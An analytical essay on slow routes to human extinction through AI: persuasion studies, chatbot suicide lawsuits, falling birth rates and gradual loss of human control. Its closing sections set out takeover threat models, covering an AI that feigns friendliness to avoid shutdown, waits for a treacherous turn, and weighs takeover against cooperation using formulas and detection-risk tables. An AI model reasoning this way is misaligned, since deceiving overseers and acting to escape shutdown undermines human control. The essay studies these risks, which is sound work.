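Experiments give limited support to the idea that personalised messages are more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a study in which 19 AI models discussed more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 people. Telling a model about the person it was talking to raised its persuasiveness by less than one percentage point on average. How developers had trained and instructed the model made a much bigger difference. But these were short conversations with strangers, so they are a poor guide to how persuasive an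 AI could be after years of conversations with the same person.

Another objection was that the scenario would favour people who ignore clever arguments, since they would survive and have children. Somebody replied that natural selection takes generations, while the scenario might take less than one. But people can learn much faster than they evolve. If those who trusted a particular adviser kept dying, their relatives would stop listening to it. An AI could delay this by giving good advice nearly all the time, but it would have to hide its influence from grieving families who wanted to know what had happened.

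Several members thought that an AI this persuasive would have easier options, such as winning over a few people and using them against everyone else. That is a reason to doubt that an AI would choose mass persuasion, but it doesn't settle whether it could work. One member suggested that arguments might work on some people and entertainment or cults on others. An AI that combined these methods wouldn't need one message that worked on everybody, but the methods together would still have to work on everybody.

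### AI against expert persuaders

AI systems can now out-argue skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

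The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Every group of human persuaders moved it less.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, compared with the control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
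| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, the AI was still ahead by about 4 points.

Its advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This is some evidence against shminux's claim that the human mind is "infinitely hackable". The tested systems had no technique that worked in a few words, and people can read only a limited amount. Later systems might find other techniques.

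Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart, so an AI may not need a sound argument to change someone's mind.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

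### How far this is from suicide

Someone who moves from 40 to 53 on a policy question has changed sides without giving anything up. A donor in the experiment gave up part of a small sum they had only just received. To persuade someone to kill themselves, an argument would have to overcome their relationships, habits, plans and fear of death, and they would have strong reasons to resist it. No ethical experiment could directly test whether an argument can do this, and the donation result is weak evidence that it can.

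The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. When people had a second chance to donate, about four and a half months after the first, the AI had no detectable effect on donations.

It matters that the effects of persuasion fade, because the wish to die often fades too. About nine in ten people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. An AI that wanted to keep billions of people in despair would have to renew its influence constantly while friends, doctors and ordinary good days helped them recover. Researchers don't yet know whether the effects last longer or add up over repeated conversations. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, since many people talk to a chatbot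 every day.

The participants were also paid volunteers. Outside an experiment, an AI would first have to get people to listen, and an estimated 2.2 billion people did not use the internet in 2025.

### The court cases

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated their son from the people who loved him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls the suit the first of its kind against the company. Another family had brought a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024. The judge allowed most of the claims in that case to proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

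OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company wrote that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The company also blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

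Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, brought for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). Their lawyers claim that the company released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and too eager to please. In February 2026 a California court combined twelve cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The order covers the Raine case (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate wrongful-death suit (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

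By July there were about two dozen suits. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the families' lawyers expected 50 or more and that the litigation could take years. On 14 October eight American states also sued. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains that the states accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. These rulings concern how and where the cases will proceed, and none decides whether a chatbot caused a death.

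One complaint, filed in October 2026, comes closer to shminux's scenario than the others. It concerns a 15-year-old boy who had no history of mental illness, according to his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). They allege that over three months ChatGPT led him, without prompting, into philosophical conversations that changed how he saw his life. No court had tested this account when the lawyers published it, and suicide usually has several causes, some of which even a close family may not know about. If the lawyers are right, the case would suggest that a chatbot can endanger someone with no known vulnerability, but it would fall far short of showing that one could do the same to most adults.

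### What user figures and trials can show

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. This does not show that ChatGPT caused their distress. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in any given year, so many people in distress would talk to such a widely used chatbot anyway.

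Individual suicides linked to chatbots can't show whether chatbots have raised the overall number. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 70,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A stable overall number wouldn't show that chatbots are harmless either. If they increased the rate among those users by 1%, about 700 more people would die each year, and the worldwide estimates are too rough to reveal the increase.

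Tests show that chatbots sometimes respond badly to questions about suicide. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND asked three chatbots 30 such questions, 100 times each. Clinicians had already rated how risky each question would be to answer. The chatbots handled the most and least risky questions largely as the clinicians would have wanted, but were inconsistent on the questions in between. That October, OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its updated model met the company's standards in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version.

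Controlled trials have looked at milder effects. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College gave about half of 210 adults access to a purpose-built therapy chatbot for four weeks, while staff monitored its conversations. Symptoms of depression improved more in this group than among those still waiting for access. In a four-week trial of 981 people by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. Lonely people may use it more, so this doesn't establish whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first.

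Neither trial could measure an effect on suicide, because a group of 1,000 people with the world's average rate would have fewer than one suicide in ten years. Researchers would need records from millions of people, or would have to track suicide rates in places where chatbots became popular at different times.

### Suicide in the news

Researchers know much more about the effect of news coverage. In 2020 Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined studies of media reports on celebrity suicides and found that suicides rose by about 13% over the following weeks. Coverage of suicide in general had no clear effect. Findings like these are why guidelines ask journalists to leave out methods, avoid presenting suicide as a solution, and tell readers where to find help.

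Coverage can also save lives. In 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song about a man who calls a crisis line and recovers. Niederkrotenthaler and different colleagues studied the 34 days when the song received the most public attention. Compared with what was expected for those days, the crisis line received almost 10,000 more calls and there were about 245 fewer suicides, a reduction of 5.5%.

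So what people read and hear can raise or lower suicide rates enough to matter a great deal to public health, but these changes are tiny compared with extinction. If the world's suicide rate rose by 13% and stayed there, about 95,000 more people would die each year, or roughly 1 in every 87,000 people.

### The "Blue Whale" claim

Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that computer viruses with some AI might one day give people suicidal thoughts. They cite as a precedent "Blue Whale", supposedly an online game in Russia in which organisers set teenagers increasingly extreme tasks. They repeat an allegation that the game killed 130 teenagers.

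The number comes from the Russian newspaper Novaya Gazeta, which reported in 2016 that 130 children had died by suicide in about six months and linked most of them to certain online groups. Journalists at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty later examined such reports and could not confirm that the game had caused any of the deaths. Membership in a group was weak evidence that the group had caused a death, because teenagers who are already unhappy may look for places to discuss suicide.

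The folklorist Alexandra Arkhipova and her colleagues then joined some of the groups, posing as players. The BBC reported in 2019 that the "organisers" they met were mostly children aged 12 to 14 who had read about the game in the news. The publicity may have done more to spread the idea than any organiser did. Some abuse did occur, and a Russian court jailed a man in 2017 for inciting suicide through such groups. But investigators have not substantiated the claim of 130 deaths, so it should not count as evidence that an automated campaign could kill large numbers of people.

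### What past mass suicides needed

More than 900 people died in November 1978 at Jonestown, a settlement in Guyana run by the American preacher Jim Jones. About 300 of them were children. Jones had moved his followers to a remote forest, where his staff held their passports and read their letters. Armed guards surrounded them on the last day. Many researchers describe Jonestown as mass murder, since the children could not consent and the adults could not safely refuse.

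Thirty-nine members of the group Heaven's Gate killed themselves in California in 1997, with no sign that anyone had forced them. They had lived together under strict rules for years, with little contact with their families. The group had attracted perhaps 200 people in the 1970s, but most had left before the deaths.

Kenyan investigators have found more than 400 bodies since 2023 in Shakahola forest, where a preacher had gathered his followers. Survivors said guards stopped people from leaving, and pathologists found signs of violence on some bodies. Prosecutors charged the preacher with murder, and he pleaded not guilty.

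These groups were small and had cut themselves off from outsiders who might have objected. A chatbot might reproduce some of these conditions, since it can become a lonely person's main companion and sound like an authority, but it can't confiscate a passport or guard a gate. An AI that controlled police or robots could do those things, but people would then know they were being held by force, and the scenario would no longer be unnoticed persuasion.

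### Whether a deadly idea could outlive its believers

Beliefs can also lead to mass death when nobody intends to die. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the idea of gradual disempowerment, gives an example from southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved.

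The belief lost credibility as its believers died. The essay compares it to a virus that kills too quickly to spread. Harmful ideas have always had this limit because they needed living people to remember them and pass them on. If AI systems began to exchange and develop ideas among themselves, an idea could survive even if it killed every person who accepted it. This is one way shminux's unplanned version could happen, since nobody would have to choose the deadly idea.

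But the lack of a limit is no reason to expect deadly ideas. A reader commented under the essay that ideas that don't depend on people may have no tendency to help or harm them. Killing humans would not help an idea spread among machines unless people were hindering it. The essay describes mass self-destruction as less likely than beliefs that persuade people to spend their resources on spreading those beliefs through AI. The Xhosa also survived. Some had refused to kill their cattle, and more than 9 million Xhosa live in South Africa today.

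### From individual deaths to extinction

Suicide causes a little over 1% of deaths worldwide. The table shows how the population would change if suicide rates were much higher, using today's figures of about 132 million births and 61 million deaths from other causes each year.

| Suicide rate | Suicides a year | All deaths a year | Effect on the population at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.7 million | 62 million | Grows by about 0.9% a year |
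| 10 times today's | 7 million | 68 million | Grows by about 0.8% a year |
| 100 times today's | 73 million | 134 million | Roughly stable |
| 200 times today's | 145 million | 206 million | Shrinks by about 0.9% a year |

The population would fall faster as deaths among young people reduced births. Even so, a suicide rate 200 times today's would take many decades to halve the population, and someone who knew 150 people would lose two or three of them to suicide every year. Families would talk to each other, and people would examine the messages on the phones and computers of the dead. Parents found some of the evidence in the current lawsuits this way. Even if the AI hid its intentions, people would almost certainly notice that so many had been confiding in it.

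To cause extinction this way, an AI would also have to persuade the people least open to it, including people who distrust machines, people whose faith forbids suicide, parents of young children, and villagers who never go online. If it persuaded all but 1 person in 10,000, about 820,000 people would survive, and they would be unusually hard to persuade.

The evidence that chatbots can respond dangerously to people in crisis justifies stronger safeguards now, even while courts decide what caused particular deaths. It does not make mass suicide a plausible route to extinction. A chatbot that contributed to 1 in 100 suicides would be a public health disaster, but those suicides would make up only about 7,000 of the world's 62 million deaths each year.

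Suicide is also preventable, and many countries have become better at preventing it. The worldwide rate has fallen by about a third since 2000. Some effective help is quite simple. Barbara Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied American veterans who went to hospital emergency departments because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Some hospitals helped patients write a plan for coping with a future crisis and telephoned them after they went home. Over the next six months, about 3% of those patients showed suicidal behaviour, compared with about 5% at hospitals that gave the usual care.

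## Population decline through fewer births and loss of human control

Humanity could die out even if everyone lived to old age, because a population that has too few children eventually disappears. Birth rates have been falling in most countries since long before modern AI existed. Some writers on AI risk worry that AI could push them even lower, and that people might meanwhile lose the power to reverse the decline.

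### Birth rates and projections

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world's total fertility rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think it has since fallen below the level that keeps the population stable. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they used recent birth registrations from countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines to calculate a rate of at most 2.19 for 2026. They put the global replacement level at about 2.20, rather than the usual 2.1, after allowing for differences between countries in death rates and sex ratios. They acknowledge that the gap between 2.19 and 2.20 is small enough to be a measurement error.

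Very low rates are no longer confined to rich countries. Most of the national figures below come from their paper.

| Place | Year | Children per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 2025 | Probably below 0.8 |
| South Korea | 2025 | 0.80 |
| Thailand | 2025 | 0.87 |
| Colombia | 2025 | 1.01 |
| Iran | 2025 | 1.35 |
| Tunisia | 2024 | 1.45 |
| Mexico | 2025 | 1.51 |
| World | 2026 | 2.23 (United Nations) or at most 2.19 (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick) |

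The estimate for Taiwan comes from *Fertility rate falls to lowest globally* (Kao and Lee, 2026), which reports that births there fell by a fifth in a single year. South Korea's fertility rate, by contrast, rose from a low of 0.72 in 2023 to 0.80 in 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea’s birthrate, the world’s lowest, rises again* (2026), and reached 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (2026). Officials credit a rise in marriages, more people in their thirties and a change in attitudes.

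The recovery may not last. South Korean births tend to follow marriages by one or two years, and marriages fell that quarter for the first time in nearly three years. Recoveries elsewhere have often faded. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) covers 55 countries and territories whose fertility rates were below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them, the rate later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of those have since dropped below 1.5 again.

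The United Nations expects the world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to the Canadian research institute IISD. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. Either way, the population will keep growing for decades, because the large generations born in the late twentieth century are still having children and people are living longer.

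The population does not come close to extinction in either projection. The United Nations expects a fertility rate of about 1.84 in 2100. If the rate stayed there, the population would take more than 3,000 years to fall to 5,000.

Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, reach a much earlier date for extinction. They found that the number of children under five per adult of childbearing age fell by 7.5% between 2019 and 2024, and assumed it would keep falling by the same percentage every five years. On that assumption, 2.8 billion people would be left in 2124 and nobody by 2394. But they took their trend from five years that included a pandemic and extended it for more than three centuries. The extended trend implies roughly half a child per woman after 100 years and a tenth of a child after 200. They dismiss a return to higher birth rates as implausible, which is a strong assumption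 about people living in the 2200s.

### Why births were falling before AI

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick separated the trend shared by 236 countries and territories since 1950 from each one's own trend. The shared trend peaked in 1978, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). The national trends now drive the decline, and 219 of them are downward. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so most of the babies born in South Korea's record low year of 2023 were conceived before many people had tried a modern chatbot.

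The two economists considered housing costs, economic insecurity, government policy, changing social norms and smartphones, and concluded that none of these could explain the decline alone. In an explanation they call speculative, they suggest that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, because education takes longer, careers are more demanding, and parents expect to spend more on each child.

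Many people still want children. In a 2024 government survey, South Koreans said their ideal number of children was 1.89 on average, more than twice the number they were having. If cost and lack of time account for much of that gap, AI could raise the birth rate by making housework, childcare or fertility treatment cheaper. People who predict that AI will lower the birth rate assume that other effects will be stronger.

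### AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that most people can't get limitless affection, patience and understanding from other humans, but developers can build an AI that readily supplies them. People satisfied with such a companion might make less effort to find a partner, and so have fewer children.

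Many people have tried an AI companion. Brian Willoughby and colleagues at Brigham Young University (2025) surveyed 2,969 American adults and found that 19% had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner. The figure was 31% for young men and 23% for young women. In the same year, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, though most users still spent more time with friends than with the AI. Neither survey can show whether anyone gave up a human relationship, and trying a chatbot once is very different from having a long-term relationship with it.

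Other researchers have looked for effects on users. Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) studied 1,131 users of Character.AI. Those with few friends were more likely to turn to the chatbot for company, and people who used it that way tended to report lower well-being. The study doesn't show whether the chatbot made them unhappy or unhappy people sought it out. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the two groups' relationships did not differ significantly. But three weeks is very short compared with the years people usually take to find a partner, and many users talk to chatbots for far longer than ten minutes a day.

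Very young children can become attached to machines too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with a warm, wordless robot and turned to it for comfort when their mothers were away. This doesn't show that they would later prefer a robot to a spouse, and Jedlička acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence yet that AI replaces human relationships in the long term.

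None of these studies counted marriages or births. To do that, researchers would have to follow thousands of single people for years and compare otherwise similar users and non-users.

The effect would also have to be enormous to threaten the species. If companions led one woman in ten to have no children when she would otherwise have had the average number, the world fertility rate would fall from about 2.2 to 2.0. To lower it to 0.7, they would have to have this effect on about two women in three, in every country. A much smaller effect could still speed up population decline in a country where the fertility rate is already low.

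### Addictive entertainment and the loss of work

Turchin and Denkenberger place their "superaddictive drug" before human-level AI, so it wouldn't need a machine that understood people better than people do. Kulveit and colleagues describe something similar in an economy run by AI. Food and land might become expensive while entertainment stayed cheap, so people could have virtual worlds full of AI characters, and drugs that keep them content, while struggling to afford a home for a family.

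Entertainment can affect births without being addictive. Eliana La Ferrara and colleagues (2012) studied the spread of a Brazilian television network whose soap operas mostly showed small families. When the signal reached an area, women there became about 5% less likely to give birth in a given year. But Francesco Billari and colleagues (2019) found that fast internet access raised births among highly educated German women, probably because it let more of them work from home.

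Addiction on the scale Turchin and Denkenberger imagine would be much easier to notice than a change in taste, because relatives, doctors and employers would see people withdraw and die young. To cause extinction, it would also have to affect nearly everyone. Existing addictive drugs harm millions of people, but most people who try them don't become addicted.

Losing work may matter more, because people often wait for a secure income before starting a family. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2019) found that marriages and births fell in American areas where competition from imports had destroyed factory jobs held by men. Those men lost their jobs while others nearby kept theirs, which may have made them less attractive as partners. If AI replaced nearly all workers and governments paid people a decent income, the effect could be quite different. Parents would have more time, but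 some people might feel that they had no useful future to offer a child. No precedent shows which effect would be larger.

### How people could lose control gradually

A low birth rate leaves people centuries to change their minds, as long as they still control the land, money and laws they would need to raise more children. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose that control without any AI rebelling. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate acts such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems can't run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence matters more and is easier to overlook, because nobody has ever lived without it.

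About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies serve people largely because people earn wages and spend them. If AI did the work more cheaply, the wages would stop. Competition would push companies to automate, as in Critch's production web. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected to vanish, which would make workers even easier to replace. The money once paid as wages would go to the owners of AI systems or, if the law allowed it, to the systems themselves. Companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people need.

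Culture has also depended on people, because harmful beliefs such as the Xhosa prophecy lost influence as their believers died. AI systems could remove that limit, and they could also test new stories and slogans much faster than societies learn to resist them. People took years to understand spam and social media, and were still learning to deal with them when chatbots arrived.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator has to worry that the police might refuse an order. This need is weaker in some oil-rich states, where the government lives on oil revenue and can ignore its citizens more. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing, surveillance and administration would need its citizens even less. It could also detect a protest early enough to stop it.

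Each of these losses makes the others harder to repair. A company that profits from AI can pay for lobbying and advertising against limits on AI. If people lose their wages, the state can support them from taxes on AI profits, but they then depend on a government that no longer needs them. If the state tries to protect people from manipulative content, it gains power over what they may read. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because solving the problem in one place means relying more on another institution that is weakening for the same reasons.

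Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", they can no longer meet basic needs, because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the second outcome as a chain of events in which AI comes into widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they can't afford to survive. It recommends ensuring that people's needs are met, which would break the chain. But this relies on the state, so Kulveit and colleagues would expect it to work only while the state still had a reason to meet those needs.

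The last step in this process is the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues explain well why institutions might need people less, but give much less reason to think institutions would stop supporting people altogether.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most accounts of existential risk from AI treat it as "decisive", meaning that a superintelligent AI causes one overwhelming event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that the risk could also be "accumulative". Smaller harms, usually discussed as ethical or social problems, would add up until society was too fragile to survive a further shock. Her example combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of people's rights.

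Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with the collapse of society, while Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that keep functioning but no longer serve people. The difference affects how likely extinction would be. A collapse would probably disable the AI too, and survivors in remote places could start again. An efficient machine economy might not leave them that chance. This outcome would also be harder to recognise as a disaster, because trains would still run and shops would still open.

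### Noticing the change and voting against it

The obvious objection is that people would see their influence shrinking and vote to stop it. Jedlička develops this objection in detail, arguing that Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow things down, such as strikes, new laws and revolts. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The workers AI threatens now are often highly educated, which may help them organise. Jedlička also doubts that all countries would give up control in the same way, because their laws and institutions differ so much.

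Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing might not be enough. Limits on AI cost money, so companies have a reason to evade them. Countries with strict limits could fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in places where people have the least influence. They therefore expect most limits only to delay the loss of control. Some voters might not want limits. Jedlička himself imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and income depend on the technology, and he notes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect.

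Early prosperity could also mislead people into thinking they are still in control. In a simplified, purely illustrative model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Voters who judged by their pay would see no reason for concern until late in the process.

Jedlička's objection is strongest for the coming years, while strikes still hurt employers and soldiers can still refuse orders. It would weaken as AI took over more jobs. People would therefore have to act while life still seemed good, and they would need to judge the risk by something other than their own pay. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how many important business decisions it makes, and how many people have close relationships with it. Governments could start collecting these figures now. Many countries already publish the share of income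 that goes to workers, so a large fall would be hard to hide.

Birth rates are even more visible, and South Korea's low birth rate has been national news for years. Governments can easily measure birth rates but have struggled to raise them. If AI companions were partly responsible for a decline, people who chose a chatbot over a partner would probably describe it as a personal decision.

### Groups that have many children

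The kind of high-fertility community that could prevent extinction already exists. The Amish, a Christian community in North America, have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 today, and their population doubles roughly every 20 years. At that rate, they would number more than 8 billion in just under 300 years. Nobody expects that growth to continue for so long, but a worldwide fertility rate of 0.7 children per woman would take longer than that to reduce humanity to a few thousand. The Amish also restrict their use of technology, so AI companions would not easily spread among them.

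High birth rates don't always last. Iranian women had more than six children on average in the early 1980s and now have 1.35. Samuel Arenberg and colleagues (2022) showed that a population can shrink in the long run even if children from large families tend to have large families, because the birth rates of the most fertile groups may also fall below replacement. Some children also leave these groups. But extinction would require birth rates to fall below replacement in every such group.

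Unlike a change in taste, loss of human control could stop these groups from growing, because it could deprive large families of the homes, food and land they need. If an automated economy drove up the price of farmland, farming communities such as the Amish would be among the first to suffer, and a government that no longer needed voters might not protect them.

Low birth rates could in turn speed up the loss of control. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2022) found that countries with ageing workforces adopt more industrial robots. A country short of workers has good reason to automate its factories, care homes and army. The more it automates, the less it depends on the people who remain.

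### Powerless people might still survive

People can lose power without dying out. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landowners who lost influence to industrialists during the Industrial Revolution. They take this as a warning that owning property doesn't guarantee power, but the landowners' descendants are still alive. Citizens of some oil-rich states have little say in government but live comfortably. Supporting everyone would take only a tiny part of a large machine economy, as Christiano argued in his exchange with Critch.

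The number of Indigenous people in North America, whose cultures Kulveit and colleagues cite as an example of flourishing but marginal ones, fell catastrophically after Europeans arrived, through disease, war and the loss of their land. The United States census counted about 237,000 Native Americans in 1900. In 2020 about 9.7 million people identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, partly because more people now choose to do so. Their recovery depended on the state eventually ending its efforts to remove them. An AI-run state might never change course, since it would have no voters or workers to press it.

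Kulveit and colleagues say only that disempowerment "could plausibly" lead to extinction, because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to live well. Critch, who is far more pessimistic, estimated in 2024 that there was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result, with the last deaths most likely between 2040 and 2050. Three years earlier, he had put a similar risk at 10% or more. He didn't calculate either figure. Low birth rates could play almost no part in an extinction that fast, because a child born in 2026 would be 24 in 2050. Most of humanity would have to die prematurely from causes such as pollution, hunger or war, and people would notice that.

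## Whether an AI would choose a slow and hidden route

Some of the slow pathways could unfold without anyone intending harm. The deliberate versions, such as an AI that secretly lowers fertility or persuades people to stop living, also assume that an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would prefer to act slowly and in secret. Most of the good arguments for secrecy are about hiding a plan until it is ready, which is much easier than hiding deaths as they happen.

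### Hiding a plan until it is ready

*Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for an online reading group, sets out how a takeover might go according to Bostrom's book:

- Researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself.
- The AI takes over most of that work, and its abilities grow very quickly.
- In a covert phase, it makes a long-term plan and pretends to be friendly.
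- In an overt phase, it carries out the plan, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

The covert phase exists because the AI is still weaker than the people controlling it, who would retrain it or shut it down if it revealed unwanted goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares such an AI to the elder daughters in *King Lear*, who declare their love for their father until he has given them his kingdom and then throw him out. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such an AI stops cooperating.

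The length of the covert phase depends on how quickly an AI can turn intelligence into power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the reading group quotes, doubts Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power. Bostrom likens a superintelligent machine's advantage over a human to a human's advantage over a mouse, and Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison. If Davis is right, an AI might need to hide for much longer, and might never become strong enough to stop hiding.

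Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that an AI would benefit from waiting a long time. It would not age, so a delay of decades might matter little. It could earn people's trust while they came to depend on it for electricity, finance, health care and important decisions. By the time it acted, they would be too weak to resist.

Both accounts describe slow preparation followed by open action. Nobody needs to die during the preparation, so doctors and registrars have no unusual harm to notice. An AI that slowly sterilised or killed people would produce such evidence from the start, while people could still respond. The reasons for keeping the preparation hidden are therefore also reasons not to kill anyone during it.

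### Acting now, later or never

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, treats the timing as a calculation. An AI earns a reward *r* at every step for doing its work. While it cooperates, there is a chance *p* at each step that people will shut it down for good. It can instead take over at a one-off cost *C*, after which nobody can shut it down. A discount factor, *γ*, measures its patience: at 0.99, a reward one step later is worth 99% as much as the same reward now. The two options are then worth:

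- cooperating for ever: *r* ÷ (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*));
- taking over at once: *γr* ÷ (1 − *γ*) − *C*.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50 times *r*, the reward per step, and takeover is worth 99 times *r* minus whatever the AI loses by taking over. The AI therefore gains from takeover unless it would lose more than about 49 steps' worth of reward. Saklakov concludes that the AI does best to take over either immediately or never, because waiting adds to the risk of shutdown without making takeover more attractive.

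That conclusion rules out a patient AI, but it assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If failure led to shutdown, an immediate attempt would be better for the AI than permanent cooperation only if its chance of success were above about 51%, even if the attempt had no other downside. A weak AI whose chances were improving could do better by waiting, as Bostrom and Yampolskiy expect.

Trust can also make takeover less attractive. If people trusted the AI enough to reduce the chance of shutdown to 0.1% per step, cooperation would be worth about 91 times *r*, and the AI would gain from takeover only if it gave up less than 8 steps' worth of reward in the process. An AI that successfully hid its intentions would thus have less reason to act on them. This applies only if the AI can get most of what it wants while cooperating, which it couldn't if its main goal was something people would never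 permit.

The slow pathways take so long that waiting becomes very risky for the AI. If there is a fixed chance each year that people discover its plan or a rival defeats it, the total chance of failure grows the longer it waits.

| Yearly chance of discovery or defeat | Chance of lasting 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |

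If the yearly risk of discovery is 5%, an AI that would be certain to succeed after staying hidden for 30 years should still act immediately if its present chance of success is above 21%. This is true however patient the AI is, because the calculation doesn't discount the future. To have an even chance of staying hidden through the 400-year decline that a fertility rate of 0.7 would bring, the AI would need a yearly risk of discovery below about 1 in 580.

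The risk of detection would change over time. It might fall during Yampolskiy's quiet preparation, as people grew more dependent on the AI and less suspicious of it. It would probably rise during a slow killing, because missing births or unexplained deaths would accumulate and more researchers would look for the cause.

### Rival AIs and newer models

Other AIs might interfere, as well as people. Turchin and Denkenberger expect a "young AI" at about human level to be under great time pressure, because its owners might switch it off and other AIs might overtake it. If it escaped, the owners would probably still have its source code and could set a copy to hunt for it.

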